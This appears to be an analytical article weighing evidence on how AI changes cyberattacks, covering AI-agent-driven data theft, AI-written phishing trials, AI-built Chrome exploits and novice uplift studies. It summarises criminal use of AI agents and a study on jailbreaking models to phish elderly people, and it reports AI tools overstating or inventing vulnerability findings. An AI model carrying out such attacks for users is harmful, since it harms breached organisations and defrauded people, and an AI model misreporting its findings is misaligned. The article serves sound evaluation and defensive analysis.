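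The strongest support for Anthropic's view comes from the activity of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They told AI agents what they wanted and left the details to the agents. Anthropic notes that such operators very often may not understand the systems they are attacking. Despite relying on AI in this way, one affiliate used the access it had gained to a software company to obtain more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations. This took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work.

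In another case, a lone French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause, used AI to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records with information on people's political opinions. The hacktivist also built a search engine where people linked to the targeted movement could be looked up by name, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of personal data.

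It is less certain how unskilled these people were. Anthropic describes AI as turning low-level hacktivists into advanced threats, but it gives no measure of this hacktivist's ability without AI. The person exploited a previously undocumented flaw and built several working tools, which a capable programmer might have done without AI, though more slowly. A third group included two computing undergraduates in China who used AI to look for flaws in security products. One had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so they were junior but hardly novices. The ShinyHunters affiliates already knew which data was worth stealing and how to extort money with it.

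Anthropic also says that its cases are not typical misuse and that it picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. The cases show that individuals can run large campaigns with AI, but not how many others tried and failed. Cisco Talos included failures and mediocre projects, so its account gives a better idea of the range of results, though its sample isn't random either.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are comparing different things. Suppose AI raises what a novice attacker can achieve from 5 to 40 on some scale, and what an expert can achieve from 70 to 90. The expert still outperforms the novice when both use AI, which fits Cisco Talos's finding that skill still decides who does better. But the novice can now carry out attacks that were out of reach a year earlier, which is Anthropic's main point. Larson's phrase is right about how novices compare with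 experts when both use AI, but has little bearing on how much novices have gained.

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) writes that AI systems all work better when skilled attackers use them, but that they can increasingly act on their own with very little prompting. Schneier worries most about people who gain the ability without the training, because they are often outsiders who have never absorbed a profession's rules and norms.

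Some of the conflict remains. If intent had replaced sophistication as the main difference between attackers, the novice with the hijacked televisions should have done about as well as the operators of Hephaestus, but the gap between them was very large. But "only as good as its operator" understates what AI can do if it means that AI can't do anything its user couldn't. The ShinyHunters affiliates got results from systems they may not have understood, and the mailer ran a platform they could not have programmed.

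The records suggest that attackers need less coding skill than they used to, but that knowing what to steal, how to profit from it and whether a result is believable still matters a great deal. The credential thief and the mailer both managed with little ability to code. Anthropic observes that people have kept control of choosing targets, making money and reviewing results, and that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a human directed every step. An attacker can therefore rely on AI almost completely for the programming and do well, provided that they can recognise a failure or have a reliable automatic test that detects it.

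Attackers' records can't show how much each skill helps, because skilled and unskilled attackers choose different targets and use different tools. In an experiment, researchers can give both groups the same task, with and without AI.

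## Controlled tests of AI-written phishing and exploits

People often claim that 54% of people click on links in AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer*, for example, takes these figures from a 2025 Microsoft report. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes the small experiment that almost certainly produced them. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person or small group.

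### The experiment behind the 54%

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants named their university and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that anyone would record their clicks. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

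| Group | What each person received | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One reworked spam email that mentioned a research seminar | 12% |
| Human experts | One email offering research work to students of any subject | 54% |
| AI alone | An email that AI wrote after looking the person up online | 54% |
| AI with a human check | The same kind of email, which a person could correct before it went out | 56% |

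The human experts did as well as the AI, but the usual summary leaves them out. The 12% comes from a single email, which the whole control group received and three people clicked on, though the summary makes it sound like a general click rate for phishing. The researchers made that email by toning down spam from their own inboxes until email programs stopped blocking it. They did not choose it as an example of typical or good phishing.

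The AI wrote to each person about their own work, while the experts sent one email to everyone in their group. This gave the AI another advantage that had little to do with its prose. When participants explained their reactions, about 40% of those in the two AI groups said the personal details made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

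The gap between 12% and 54% is probably not due to chance, even with groups this small. But the tie between AI and the experts is imprecise, because a single click changes a group's rate by four points and a second run could easily have put either rate 20 points higher or lower. The participants were also probably easier to reach than most victims, since they expected emails about their field and had told the researchers what it was. On the other hand, only 60 of the 101 either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have seen the email.

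The last two groups come close to a direct test of overreliance, because nobody read the emails in one group before they went out, while a person checked those in the other. The checker changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by one or a few words, and corrected the background research for 8%. This raised the click rate by two points, less than a single extra click would have. The researchers later graded the unchecked emails too, and would have left 71% of them alone and changed only the wording or structure of the rest. In a set of AI-written emails from 2023, three-quarters had needed changes to be credible or relevant. Skipping the check therefore seems to have weakened the attack much less in 2024 than it would have a year earlier.

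Still, these users were careful. They had compared several models and tested their instructions at length, so they had done most of their checking before sending the first email. TA4903's blank and mismatched emails suggest that the attacker checked neither the system nor its output.

In the experiment, researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI tool did both for about four cents. An attacker who gets the same click rate from AI as from an expert can therefore reach far more people for the same money.

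### AI agents against human testers

The 2024 result differed from earlier tests, in which people usually did a little better than AI. In one of these, IBM sent phishing emails to more than 800 employees of a healthcare organisation, and the human-written version narrowly beat the AI's. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date.

The best-known later comparison is Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025). Hoxhunt sells phishing training and sends simulated attacks to its customers' employees as part of it. It has compared AI's simulated attacks with its human testers' three times. In 2023, 2.9% of recipients clicked on the AI's links and 4.2% on the testers'. By November 2024 the rates were 2.1% and 2.3%. In March 2025 the AI's rate was higher, at 2.78% against 2.25%.

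Hoxhunt presents this as a lead of 24% and calls it AI's "Skynet Moment". The AI got about five more clicks per thousand emails. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, since the AI agent sent 70,000 simulations in each of the last two rounds. But the comparison may not have been fair, because Hoxhunt doesn't say whether it assigned recipients at random or how many emails the human testers sent. Some of the AI's attacks were also human-written ones that Hoxhunt had told it to improve, so its score partly reflects human work.

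The rise since 2023 is even harder to interpret. The first round used ChatGPT 3.5 with a single prompt, while the later ones used an agent that knew each recipient's role and country and that Hoxhunt kept refining. Hoxhunt warns that its 2023 click rates are not directly comparable with those of 2025.

Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that every recipient had taken Hoxhunt's training. The click rate for human-written attacks almost halved in two years, and the AI's rate in 2025 was slightly below its 2023 rate. The AI may have overtaken the human testers partly because employees had got better at recognising the testers' emails. Osterman Research suggested repeating the test on people with other training, which would also show how the AI performs against less practised readers.

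Hoxhunt has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it sells training that uses the same agent. But its testers are professionals, so they are harder to match than most criminals. If AI writing in itself made lures worse, the AI probably could not have matched them.

Newer trials add limited evidence. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 older volunteers in California each received one to three AI-written phishing emails. Some clicked, but no group received human-written emails for comparison.

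*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (May 2026) compares AI-written spear phishing emails with real ones, but it measures readers' opinions instead of clicks. One group saw three AI-written emails and another saw three real ones, and both groups also saw two harmless messages. Readers found the AI-written emails less suspicious. They were also less suspicious when an email was more personal or its sender more credible. The real emails came from a database that APWG runs for its members to share phishing they have identified, so the sample may leave out criminals' most convincing attacks.

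### Does good spelling give a lure away?

Larson's argument that flawless spelling can make a lure less believable depends on what readers expect. The experiments above compared emails that differed in story, sender and personal detail as well as language. None tested her argument by sending the same email with and without mistakes.

Their results still make her argument look doubtful. Heiding and colleagues sorted participants' comments by subject, with one category for text, spelling, grammar and layout. Participants cited this category as a reason for trust equally often for the AI's emails and the experts'. If polish had put many readers off, the AI's emails should have scored worse there. Participants' most common reason for suspicion was the sender.

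Hoxhunt's November 2024 round gives Larson's claim a little support. The AI did better than the human testers against novices but worse against experienced users. Experienced users may have learned to recognise AI's style, but Hoxhunt doesn't explain the difference. By March 2025, the AI was at least as effective as the humans at every skill level.

Readers' expectations may also be changing. Osterman Research noted that ordinary people now use AI to write their emails too, which raises the general standard. It could not say whether this would make polished phishing harder to notice or whether near-perfect prose would become a sign of AI use. Larson's argument depends on people continuing to write badly, and fewer do when their email programs offer to correct the text.

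A reader's expectations also depend on who the sender claims to be. Recipients expect correct English from a government department or a bank, so mistakes look suspicious, but they may expect a hurried, untidy note from a colleague whose style they know. Larson is most likely to be right about messages that impersonate such a colleague. TA4903 has mostly posed as government bodies and businesses that the recipient may never have dealt with, so excessive polish is probably not much of a problem for it.

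### Why an obvious flaw can help a scammer

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that bad lures can also help the attacker. The scam in the title promises the victim a share of a fortune and then asks for money to release it. On one website that collected such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and a further 34% mentioned a different West African country, although by then many people associated Nigeria with this fraud. The scammers had invented everything else in their stories and could easily have claimed to be from Switzerland.

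Herley explains that emailing one more person costs a scammer almost nothing, but everyone who replies takes up time, because the scammer has to write back and perhaps telephone. Most of those who reply will become suspicious before they pay, which makes them false positives for the scammer.

Suppose that *N* people receive the email and a fraction *d* of them would eventually pay. Each payer brings a net gain *G*, and each conversation with a non-payer costs *C*. If a share *t* of the payers and a share *f* of the non-payers reply, the scammer's expected profit is

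*N* × [*d* × *t* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *f* × *C*].

When everyone replies, the scammer makes a profit only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain from a payer must be more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. Far fewer than one in a hundred people would fall for this scam, so the scammer has to keep nearly all the others from replying. An absurd story puts them off, and the people who still answer are unusually gullible.

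To see how this can be profitable, suppose a scammer can send a million people either a believable email or a ridiculous one. Each person who pays earns the scammer $1,500, and each conversation with someone who doesn't pay wastes $50 worth of the scammer's time.

| | Believable email | Ridiculous email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 50 |
| People who pay | 20 | 10 |
| Gain from payers | $30,000 | $15,000 |
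| Cost of other replies | $49,000 | $2,000 |
| Result | $19,000 loss | $13,000 profit |

The believable email yields twice as many victims but loses money. Herley accepts that a less outlandish story would probably attract more replies and more people who would pay. In his model, a less persuasive lure can therefore be more profitable for the sender.

There is little evidence for the explanation. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had counted the emails people receive but had no data on which ones succeed. The crude emails might come from beginners who rarely earn anything, while a smaller number of better emails make most of the money. Analysts who see many bad AI-written lures likewise can't tell from the number alone whether those lures are profitable.

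Even if Herley is right, the argument applies only to frauds in which each reply creates a lot of work for the attacker. Herley also mentions the scam in which someone takes over a Facebook account and claims to be stuck in London without money. Romance and investment frauds that depend on weeks of conversation probably work similarly.

The idea that obvious flaws help attackers by screening out wary people does not fit most phishing for passwords. A fake login page handles every visitor automatically, so someone who becomes suspicious and leaves takes up none of the attacker's time. Herley points out that emptying stolen bank accounts does take work, but a clumsy email doesn't help the thief tell which accounts are worth emptying. Device code phishing is similarly automated, so a blank email from TA4903 loses people who might have followed the instructions. The group's older payment fraud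 is a closer fit, because a person has to deal with anyone who replies. Even there, the best victim is an employee with authority to change a supplier's bank details rather than the most gullible person, and an obvious flaw may make that employee phone the supplier.

Herley's formula also suggests that AI could remove the benefit of looking foolish. If an LLM carries on the conversations, *C* falls and a scammer can profitably answer many more doubtful people. A believable first email then becomes the better choice even for the Nigerian scam. In the example above, it would be more profitable than the ridiculous one once a wasted conversation cost less than about $16.

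### Two Chrome exploits by professionals

Dolan-Gavitt (2026) reports in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that XBOW, a company that tests software with AI agents, built a full exploit chain for Chrome in six days, from August 2 to 7, 2026, using about $40,000 of AI services. XBOW estimates that a team of four would have needed six to nine months before language models. XBOW's own first submission, also made with AI, took two months.

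The agents did the searching, testing and building. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied background, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to combine. The $40,000 doesn't include the researchers' time. Four people working for six to nine months is 24 to 36 months of labour, but comparing that with the six days requires knowing how many people worked during those days and for how long. The old estimate is also the company's own. Google paid $250,000 for the chain, which is good evidence that it worked, but not that building it would once have taken half a year.

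*I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, from another security company, Hacktron, describes a much cheaper attempt on an easier target, an application containing a copy of Chrome that was nine major versions out of date. The work took a week and required $2,283 in AI charges and about 20 hours of human help. The model tried 27 approaches that failed before it found one that worked. The researcher wrote none of the exploit and didn't teach the model how to write it, but spent the 20 hours noticing when it was repeating itself, ending hopeless sessions and directing it to better options.

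These two results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an exploit is bad because AI wrote it. They also make it more believable that BlueMoon's developer could have used AI to finish in the three weeks available.

The tests reveal much less about careless users, because the people in both tests did what Larson says careless attackers leave out. XBOW's researchers questioned the output. Hacktron's let the model write all the code but knew from experience when it was stuck, and the company had built similar exploits by hand in 2022. Someone without that experience might have paid for the same 27 failures and then given up or kept paying. The tests show what AI can do for a competent user but don't measure how often an incompetent one would succeed.

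To count as a success, each exploit only had to open a calculator program on a test machine, the customary proof that an attacker could have run anything. Neither company measured how much noise its exploit made or how often it would fail on strangers' computers, which are the faults Larson finds in BlueMoon. Companies are also more likely to publish AI's successes than its failures.

### Trials with novices

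Experiments with beginners test people more like those Larson describes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call them human uplift studies, meaning randomised trials or similar tests of how access to AI changes people's performance. Security researchers usually give participants "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a prepared system and finding a hidden piece of text.

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues report on 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some had code written by AI models of mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis, which treated each task as a separate small study, estimated a 59% chance that a random person with AI code would outdo a random person without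 it, but the margin of error included 50%, which would mean no effect.

The weaker participants gained most. Among people who had done tasks both with and without AI, roughly the bottom three-fifths closed 47% of their gap to the best performers. The novices could hardly have checked the code by reading it, but it still helped them on average.

The research organisation RAND ran a larger trial for Britain's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. According to *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), 157 people took part, and half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants attempted three complete attack chains. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technically trained people.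 Almost nobody finished the harder two, with or without AI.

Most of the differences in the RAND trial were too small to rule out chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain, and the researchers think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half of those with AI had requests refused, which slowed them down. Nothing in the trial suggests that AI made beginners perform worse than they would have alone. The trial suggests that in 2025 a chatbot could not enable someone without skills to complete a difficult attack, which fits Cisco Talos's view that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can add.

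Competitions have more participants, but the participants choose whether to use AI. The security training company Hack The Box held one called NeuroGrid on 20–23 November 2025. Its briefing, *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams overall but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. People who already build AI agents may be better at such contests anyway, so some of this advantage is probably not due to the AI.

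One NeuroGrid result also sounds like overreliance. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams and that their agents got stuck in loops. The analysis linked this to limited supervision. The best AI teams were several times faster than their human rivals. Poor supervision therefore slowed teams down, but lower-ranked AI teams still had the largest advantage in the number of challenges solved.

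Supervising an AI may be a different skill from hacking. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares participants' scores in another contest with their self-rated experience. Of those who knew little about such contests but a lot about AI, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Of those who knew little about either, 85% solved one challenge or none. Only three people had contest experience but little knowledge of AI, and two of them solved at most one challenge. The highest scores went to people strong in both.

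The groups were small and people often misjudge their own ability, but the pattern is plausible. It makes "only as good as its operator" more precise, since an operator could be good at using AI and know very little about security. Larson's careless attackers may lack either kind of knowledge.

The clearest sign of AI making security work worse comes from reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. In EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), novices with AI understood programs as well as experts did. But when people used AI to look for vulnerabilities, it reported flaws that weren't there, which hurt their performance. Checking the results still required expert knowledge. GTG-1002 had a similar problem with Claude overstating findings.

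### The same challenges a few months later

All of these trials used models from 2025, and at least one result is already out of date. In April 2026, members of the RAND team gave the challenges from their own trial to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and almost none finished the harder challenges, even with a chatbot's help.

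The researchers gave the agent simple requests that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in mainly when a process froze. They concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That conclusion goes further than their test, because they ran the agent themselves and had designed the original trial. A novice might not notice a frozen process or know what to do about it. Still, the user's skill is likely to matter much less with an agent that needs so little help than with a chatbot.

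The result is strong evidence against the broad form of Larson's remark about operators. It is less relevant to her complaint that AI-made attacks are careless. A phishing email lacks the built-in check of a capture-the-flag challenge, where the agent either has or hasn't found the hidden text.

The RAND systems also had nobody watching them, so an agent could make any amount of noise without losing access. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests should include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Such tests would cost more and their results would depend on how good the defenders were, but they could measure whether an attack by an unskilled person with an AI agent succeeds before somebody notices it.

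## Attack counts, victim surveys and the advice to defenders

The harm attackers do depends on how many attacks they launch as well as how good each one is, so worse attacks can claim more victims. In an invented example, a criminal writes 1,000 careful emails and 2% of them succeed, which makes 20 victims. With AI, the same criminal can send 20,000 careless emails in the same time, and 0.3% of those that arrive succeed, which makes 60 victims if they all arrive.

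| | Sent | Delivered | Success rate once delivered | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful emails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Careless emails, no filter | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| Careless emails, filters stop 80% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.3% | 12 |

Each careless email is less than a sixth as likely to work, but together they claim three times as many victims. The result reverses if the careless emails share a pattern that lets filters stop 80% of them. Careless attacks claim more victims when their number grows by a larger factor than their chance of success shrinks, counting every blocked email as a failure. Here the number grows by a factor of 20, while the chance of success shrinks by a factor of about 7 without filters and about 33 with them. Both approaches claim the same number of victims if filters stop two-thirds of the careless emails.

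Real filters would also stop some of the careful emails, which would favour the careless approach. The size of each loss matters too. If each victim of a careful email to an accounts department loses $50,000 and each victim of a careless one loses $10,000, the 20 victims of the careful emails lose $1 million in total, and the 60 victims of the careless ones lose $600,000.

### Shared patterns and unique messages

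The example depends heavily on whether AI-made attacks share a pattern, and Proofpoint has described this in opposite ways. Larson says AI-built phishing sites look alike, but according to The Hacker News, the company argued in October 2026 that AI gives every recipient a different message, so filters have no template to match.

The article's main example was an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each enquiry came from a different account, concerned a different property and used different words, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. The only evidence that AI wrote the enquiries is that it could easily have done so. The article doesn't report how many agents joined a meeting. One enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m. and led to an "urgent" invitation 13 minutes later, which a wary agent might have found odd.

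Figures from Cofense, another email security company, suggest that both descriptions are partly right. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 76% of the links that began an attack in 2025 appeared only once among Cofense's customers, but 94% of those links led to infrastructure the company had seen before. A filter that only recognises old links would miss most of these attacks. Recognising the servers behind them could catch many more, but not all, because some criminals use commercial services such as Lovable, and blocking a whole service would also block its legitimate sites.

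### What attack counts measure

Cofense also counted a phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year* (2026). That is about 1.7 million emails a year, up from about 750,000. Cofense credits AI with the increase, but the count doesn't separate AI-written emails from others. It would also rise if Cofense gained customers or improved its detection.

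Proofpoint published a similar count in the week of Larson's talk. It detected 4.5 times as many phishing emails in Europe as in 2025, and 1.5 times as many in the rest of the world, TechRadar reports. Detections per million incoming messages in Europe rose less, by a factor of 3.2, so part of the increase probably came from scanning more mail. Attackers everywhere can use AI, so AI alone doesn't explain why Europe's increase was so much larger, but it may have contributed by helping attackers write in languages they don't know. Malware attacks in Europe fell over the same period.

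Huntress reported the most dramatic figure, a 1,380% rise in device code phishing, which tricks victims into approving the attacker's sign-in. The company counts incidents among the organisations it protects, and compares July–December 2025 with January–April 2026. The later total is nearly 15 times the earlier one, though it covers four months instead of six. If Huntress did not adjust for this, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold.

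Much of this rise probably has causes other than AI. Few criminals used the method before the autumn of 2025, so the starting point was low. Some attackers also switched to it from other kinds of fraud, as TA4903 did, so attacks as a whole rose by less. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), Huntress links much of the activity to subscription services that combine phishing kits, servers and AI features. Their customers also benefit from ordinary automation and a way around the 15-minute limit on codes. Because no two lures were identical, Huntress inferred that attackers had used AI to personalise them, but a conventional mailing program can also vary names and details.

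Kyle Hanslovan, the chief executive of Huntress, said that a customer of these services doesn't have to be a systems engineer. If he is right, the services increase the number of people able to attack, however much of the work AI does. Isolating AI's share would require comparing customers who had the AI features with customers of the same service who did not, and Huntress has not published such a comparison.

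The security company Push Security found about 37.5 times as many phishing pages for the same method, according to ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026). One attacker can put up many pages that nobody visits, so the number of pages can grow much faster than the number of victims.

Counts also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) shows phishing with QR codes falling from 18.7 million attacks in March to 8.3 million in June, although attackers still had the same AI tools. Email campaigns reported to APWG dropped from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that email systems increasingly stop users from forwarding phishing messages to the group because the systems treat the reports as dangerous.

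Tracking particular attackers gives better evidence that AI increases the volume of attacks. SC Media's *AI helps Russian-speaking GreyVibe run five parallel attack chains on Ukrainian targets* describes a group that used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an image generator against military, government and business targets. The security company WithSecure rated the group's methods below those of an experienced state-backed group, but GreyVibe still ran five kinds of attack at once. Nobody knows how many it could have run without AI.

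### Low-effort attacks that reach their targets

Alex Holland said that attackers were giving up quality for speed, but that their basic campaigns "still work". HP's report on the last quarter of 2025 gives examples. In one campaign, AI-generated scripts delivered malware through a link in a fake invoice, then sent the victim to Booking.com so that nothing seemed wrong. In others, unrelated groups assembled attacks from the same cheap, ready-made parts, IT-Online reports.

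By HP's count, at least 14% of email threats had got past a scanner. That figure is a weak test of Holland's remark because it includes threats made without AI. HP would have to publish separate rates for threats made with and without AI to show whether AI helps or hurts attackers.

The figure also concerns only the first obstacle, because "work" here means that the attack got past the filters and a user opened it. HP's software opens risky files inside a sealed part of the computer, where malware can run without reaching anything else, and the company says its customers have reported no breaches. The figure is still relevant to Larson's claim because many organisations have no such protection and rely on the filter and the user.

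### What Verizon found in breach records

Counts of breaches measure attackers' success better than counts of emails because they leave out failed attacks. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person. Almost a hundred organisations contribute records, including police forces, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins.

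For its section on AI, Verizon compared these records with Anthropic's data on 793 people banned for malicious use of Claude. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a system, more than any other method. But phishing started 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before, and Verizon says that share has "barely moved" in several years. It should have grown if AI had made phishing much more effective.

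Verizon's researchers suggest that AI may not be raising the success rate of phishing against organisations. They write that AI can help a less experienced group write reasonably well in the victim's language, but that this may not be enough to fool more people. This is the best statistical support for Larson's view that AI has not significantly changed the threat. It doesn't support her further claim that AI makes attacks worse, since phishing's share didn't fall either.

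Phishing could still account for 16% of breaches if its victims doubled, as long as breaches of every kind doubled too. Verizon examined more breaches than ever before, but partly because it had got better at collecting records in bulk, so the higher total doesn't show whether breaches became more common. The report also leaves out fraud against individuals, where AI-written messages may be more useful. Its records end in October 2025, just as criminals were taking up device code phishing.

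Attackers may also be using AI for tasks other than phishing. Anthropic found that AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6% over the year it studied, while the use of AI to find valid accounts inside an already breached network rose by 8.9%. An attacker who gets better at finding these accounts could do more damage without changing phishing's share of breaches.

Exploiting software flaws grew more than any other way attackers first get in. It started 31% of breaches, up from 20%, and became the most common way in for the first time. It also made up 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) connects this growth with AI, saying that AI is cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

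The full report is more cautious and gives another explanation. A US government agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. In 2025 the median organisation had 16 flaws from the list to fix, up from 11 a year earlier. Organisations completely fixed only 26% of their listed flaws, down from 38%. With more unfixed flaws available, attackers could have broken into more systems without AI. AI may also have helped them, but breach records rarely show how an attacker built an exploit.

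### Ransomware victims' opinions of AI

Proofpoint's survey of ransomware victims, published in July 2026, appears to contradict Larson most directly. The company questioned 953 security professionals in 12 countries in March and April. Of those whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack, 28% said AI had made the attack significantly more effective and 37% said somewhat more effective, for the headline total of 65%. Only 9% reported no evidence of AI. Proofpoint didn't disclose in its announcement how many of the 953 had been victims.

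Few of these victims can have known whether the attacker used AI, because victims normally can't see the attacker's prompts. Even specialists often get this wrong, as Sophos found when it reviewed its staff's tags. A victim who established that the attacker had used AI would still have to judge how the attack would have gone without it.

The survey question also excludes the failures Larson describes, because an organisation counts as a victim only if the attack at least partly succeeded. Suppose AI made half of all attempts fail immediately and the other half slightly more convincing. Victims would see only the convincing half and could truthfully report that AI had helped their attackers, even though attackers as a group had done worse.

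Respondents may also have had a personal reason to mention AI, since someone responsible for an organisation's security may find it easier to blame an advanced attack than a missed update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports that a third of respondents said their email security had missed the attack entirely, and a quarter blamed gaps or wrong settings in their own controls. However, victims could reasonably say, as they did in 40% of cases, that employees had suspected nothing because the attack looked authentic. That counts against the idea that most successful lures are obviously poor, whoever wrote them.

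Proofpoint used stronger wording in its marketing. The web page for its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026) says that 65% of victims "confirmed" that AI had made the attack more effective, but they had only given their opinion.

The answers also vary by country in ways that differences in the attacks alone can't easily explain. In the United States, 81% of victims said AI had made the attack more effective. In Singapore, 68% did, but only 10% chose "significantly" (Proofpoint, 2026). (The headline of the Singapore announcement gives 65%, apparently the worldwide figure.) Attackers may treat the two countries differently, but people may also differ in how readily they attribute an attack to AI.

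The ransom payment figures also raise doubts about the sample. In the survey, 54% of victims worldwide and 93% of those in the United States said they had paid, whereas 31% of victims in Verizon's records had paid. The two groups differ, but such a large gap suggests that neither set of figures applies to ransomware victims in general.

Surveys and breach records disagree even on how attackers got in, which investigators can often find out. *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), Sophos' survey of 2,158 people whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks, found that exploited software flaws were no longer the most common cause, after three years in which they had been. Verizon found the reverse, though its figure covers breaches of every kind. Sophos also found that median ransom demands and payments had fallen while the average cost of recovery had risen, so criminals may be earning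 less from each victim while the victim loses more.

Complaints to the police have some of the same problems. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million. But victims can report AI only if they notice or suspect it, and the figure doesn't show how much the same criminals would have taken without it. The FBI also recorded about $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise. AI-related losses from all crimes were less than a third of that, so most of the business email compromise losses can't have come from complaints involving AI.

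Perceived risk can also rise while reported harm falls. In a survey of British security chiefs by Proofpoint (2026), the share who expected a serious attack within a year rose from 63% to 74%, while the share who reported a serious loss of data fell from 74% to 62%.

### Larson's colleagues and the business of alarm

A few days after Larson's talk, Proofpoint's chief executive, Sumit Dhawan, told customers in London that defenders have less and less time. Dhawan cited a theft that took 27 seconds, and said that a set of AI agents could now find weaknesses, launch attacks and create several phishing campaigns automatically. TechRadar reports that when asked about the threat afterwards, Dhawan said the problem was what organisations did about it, not whether it was hype.

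Daniel Blackford, the head of threat research, warned that defenders' lead was shrinking, but he also said that attackers were still learning how best to use AI. That puts him closer to Larson, who described the mistakes attackers make while they learn. Both can be right if AI-assisted attacks are often careless in 2026 and become less so each year as attackers learn. They disagree about whether the landscape has already changed. Blackford thinks it has, while Larson told her audience that it had not changed significantly.

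Dhawan was speaking at a sales event and used the same speech to promote Proofpoint's new approach to protecting people and AI agents. The interview also covered the company's purchase of two other security companies. Other companies also tend to warn about problems that their own products address. HP says that detection can't keep up and sells software that isolates threats. Cofense says that filters miss too much and recommends analysing emails after delivery, a service it sells. Huntress says that the warning signs have moved from emails to accounts, which it monitors for customers.

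Their figures may still be accurate. A company that protects accounts is well placed to notice attacks on them, and may have entered the business because it saw the problem early. But it also has a reason to publish the figure that rose 1,380%, leave out those that barely changed, and mention AI wherever it might be involved. Even Larson's message may help Proofpoint commercially by reassuring customers who have already bought its filters.

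### Which defences, and how fast

Larson ended her talk by telling defenders that "attacks are attacks" and that AI generally doesn't matter to them, Infosecurity Magazine reported. There is good evidence for her claim about which defences organisations need, but her advice also depends on those defences keeping up, which is doubtful.

Verizon largely agrees with Larson about the choice of defences. Its researchers found that attackers mainly use AI to automate techniques that defenders already know how to detect. They concluded that organisations don't need to reinvent their defences but do need to keep pace with faster attacks. Of the listed flaws that attackers were exploiting almost every day, 80% had been publicly recorded before 2024. Research presented around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 also found that attacks had gained speed and scale but used the same methods,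 according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

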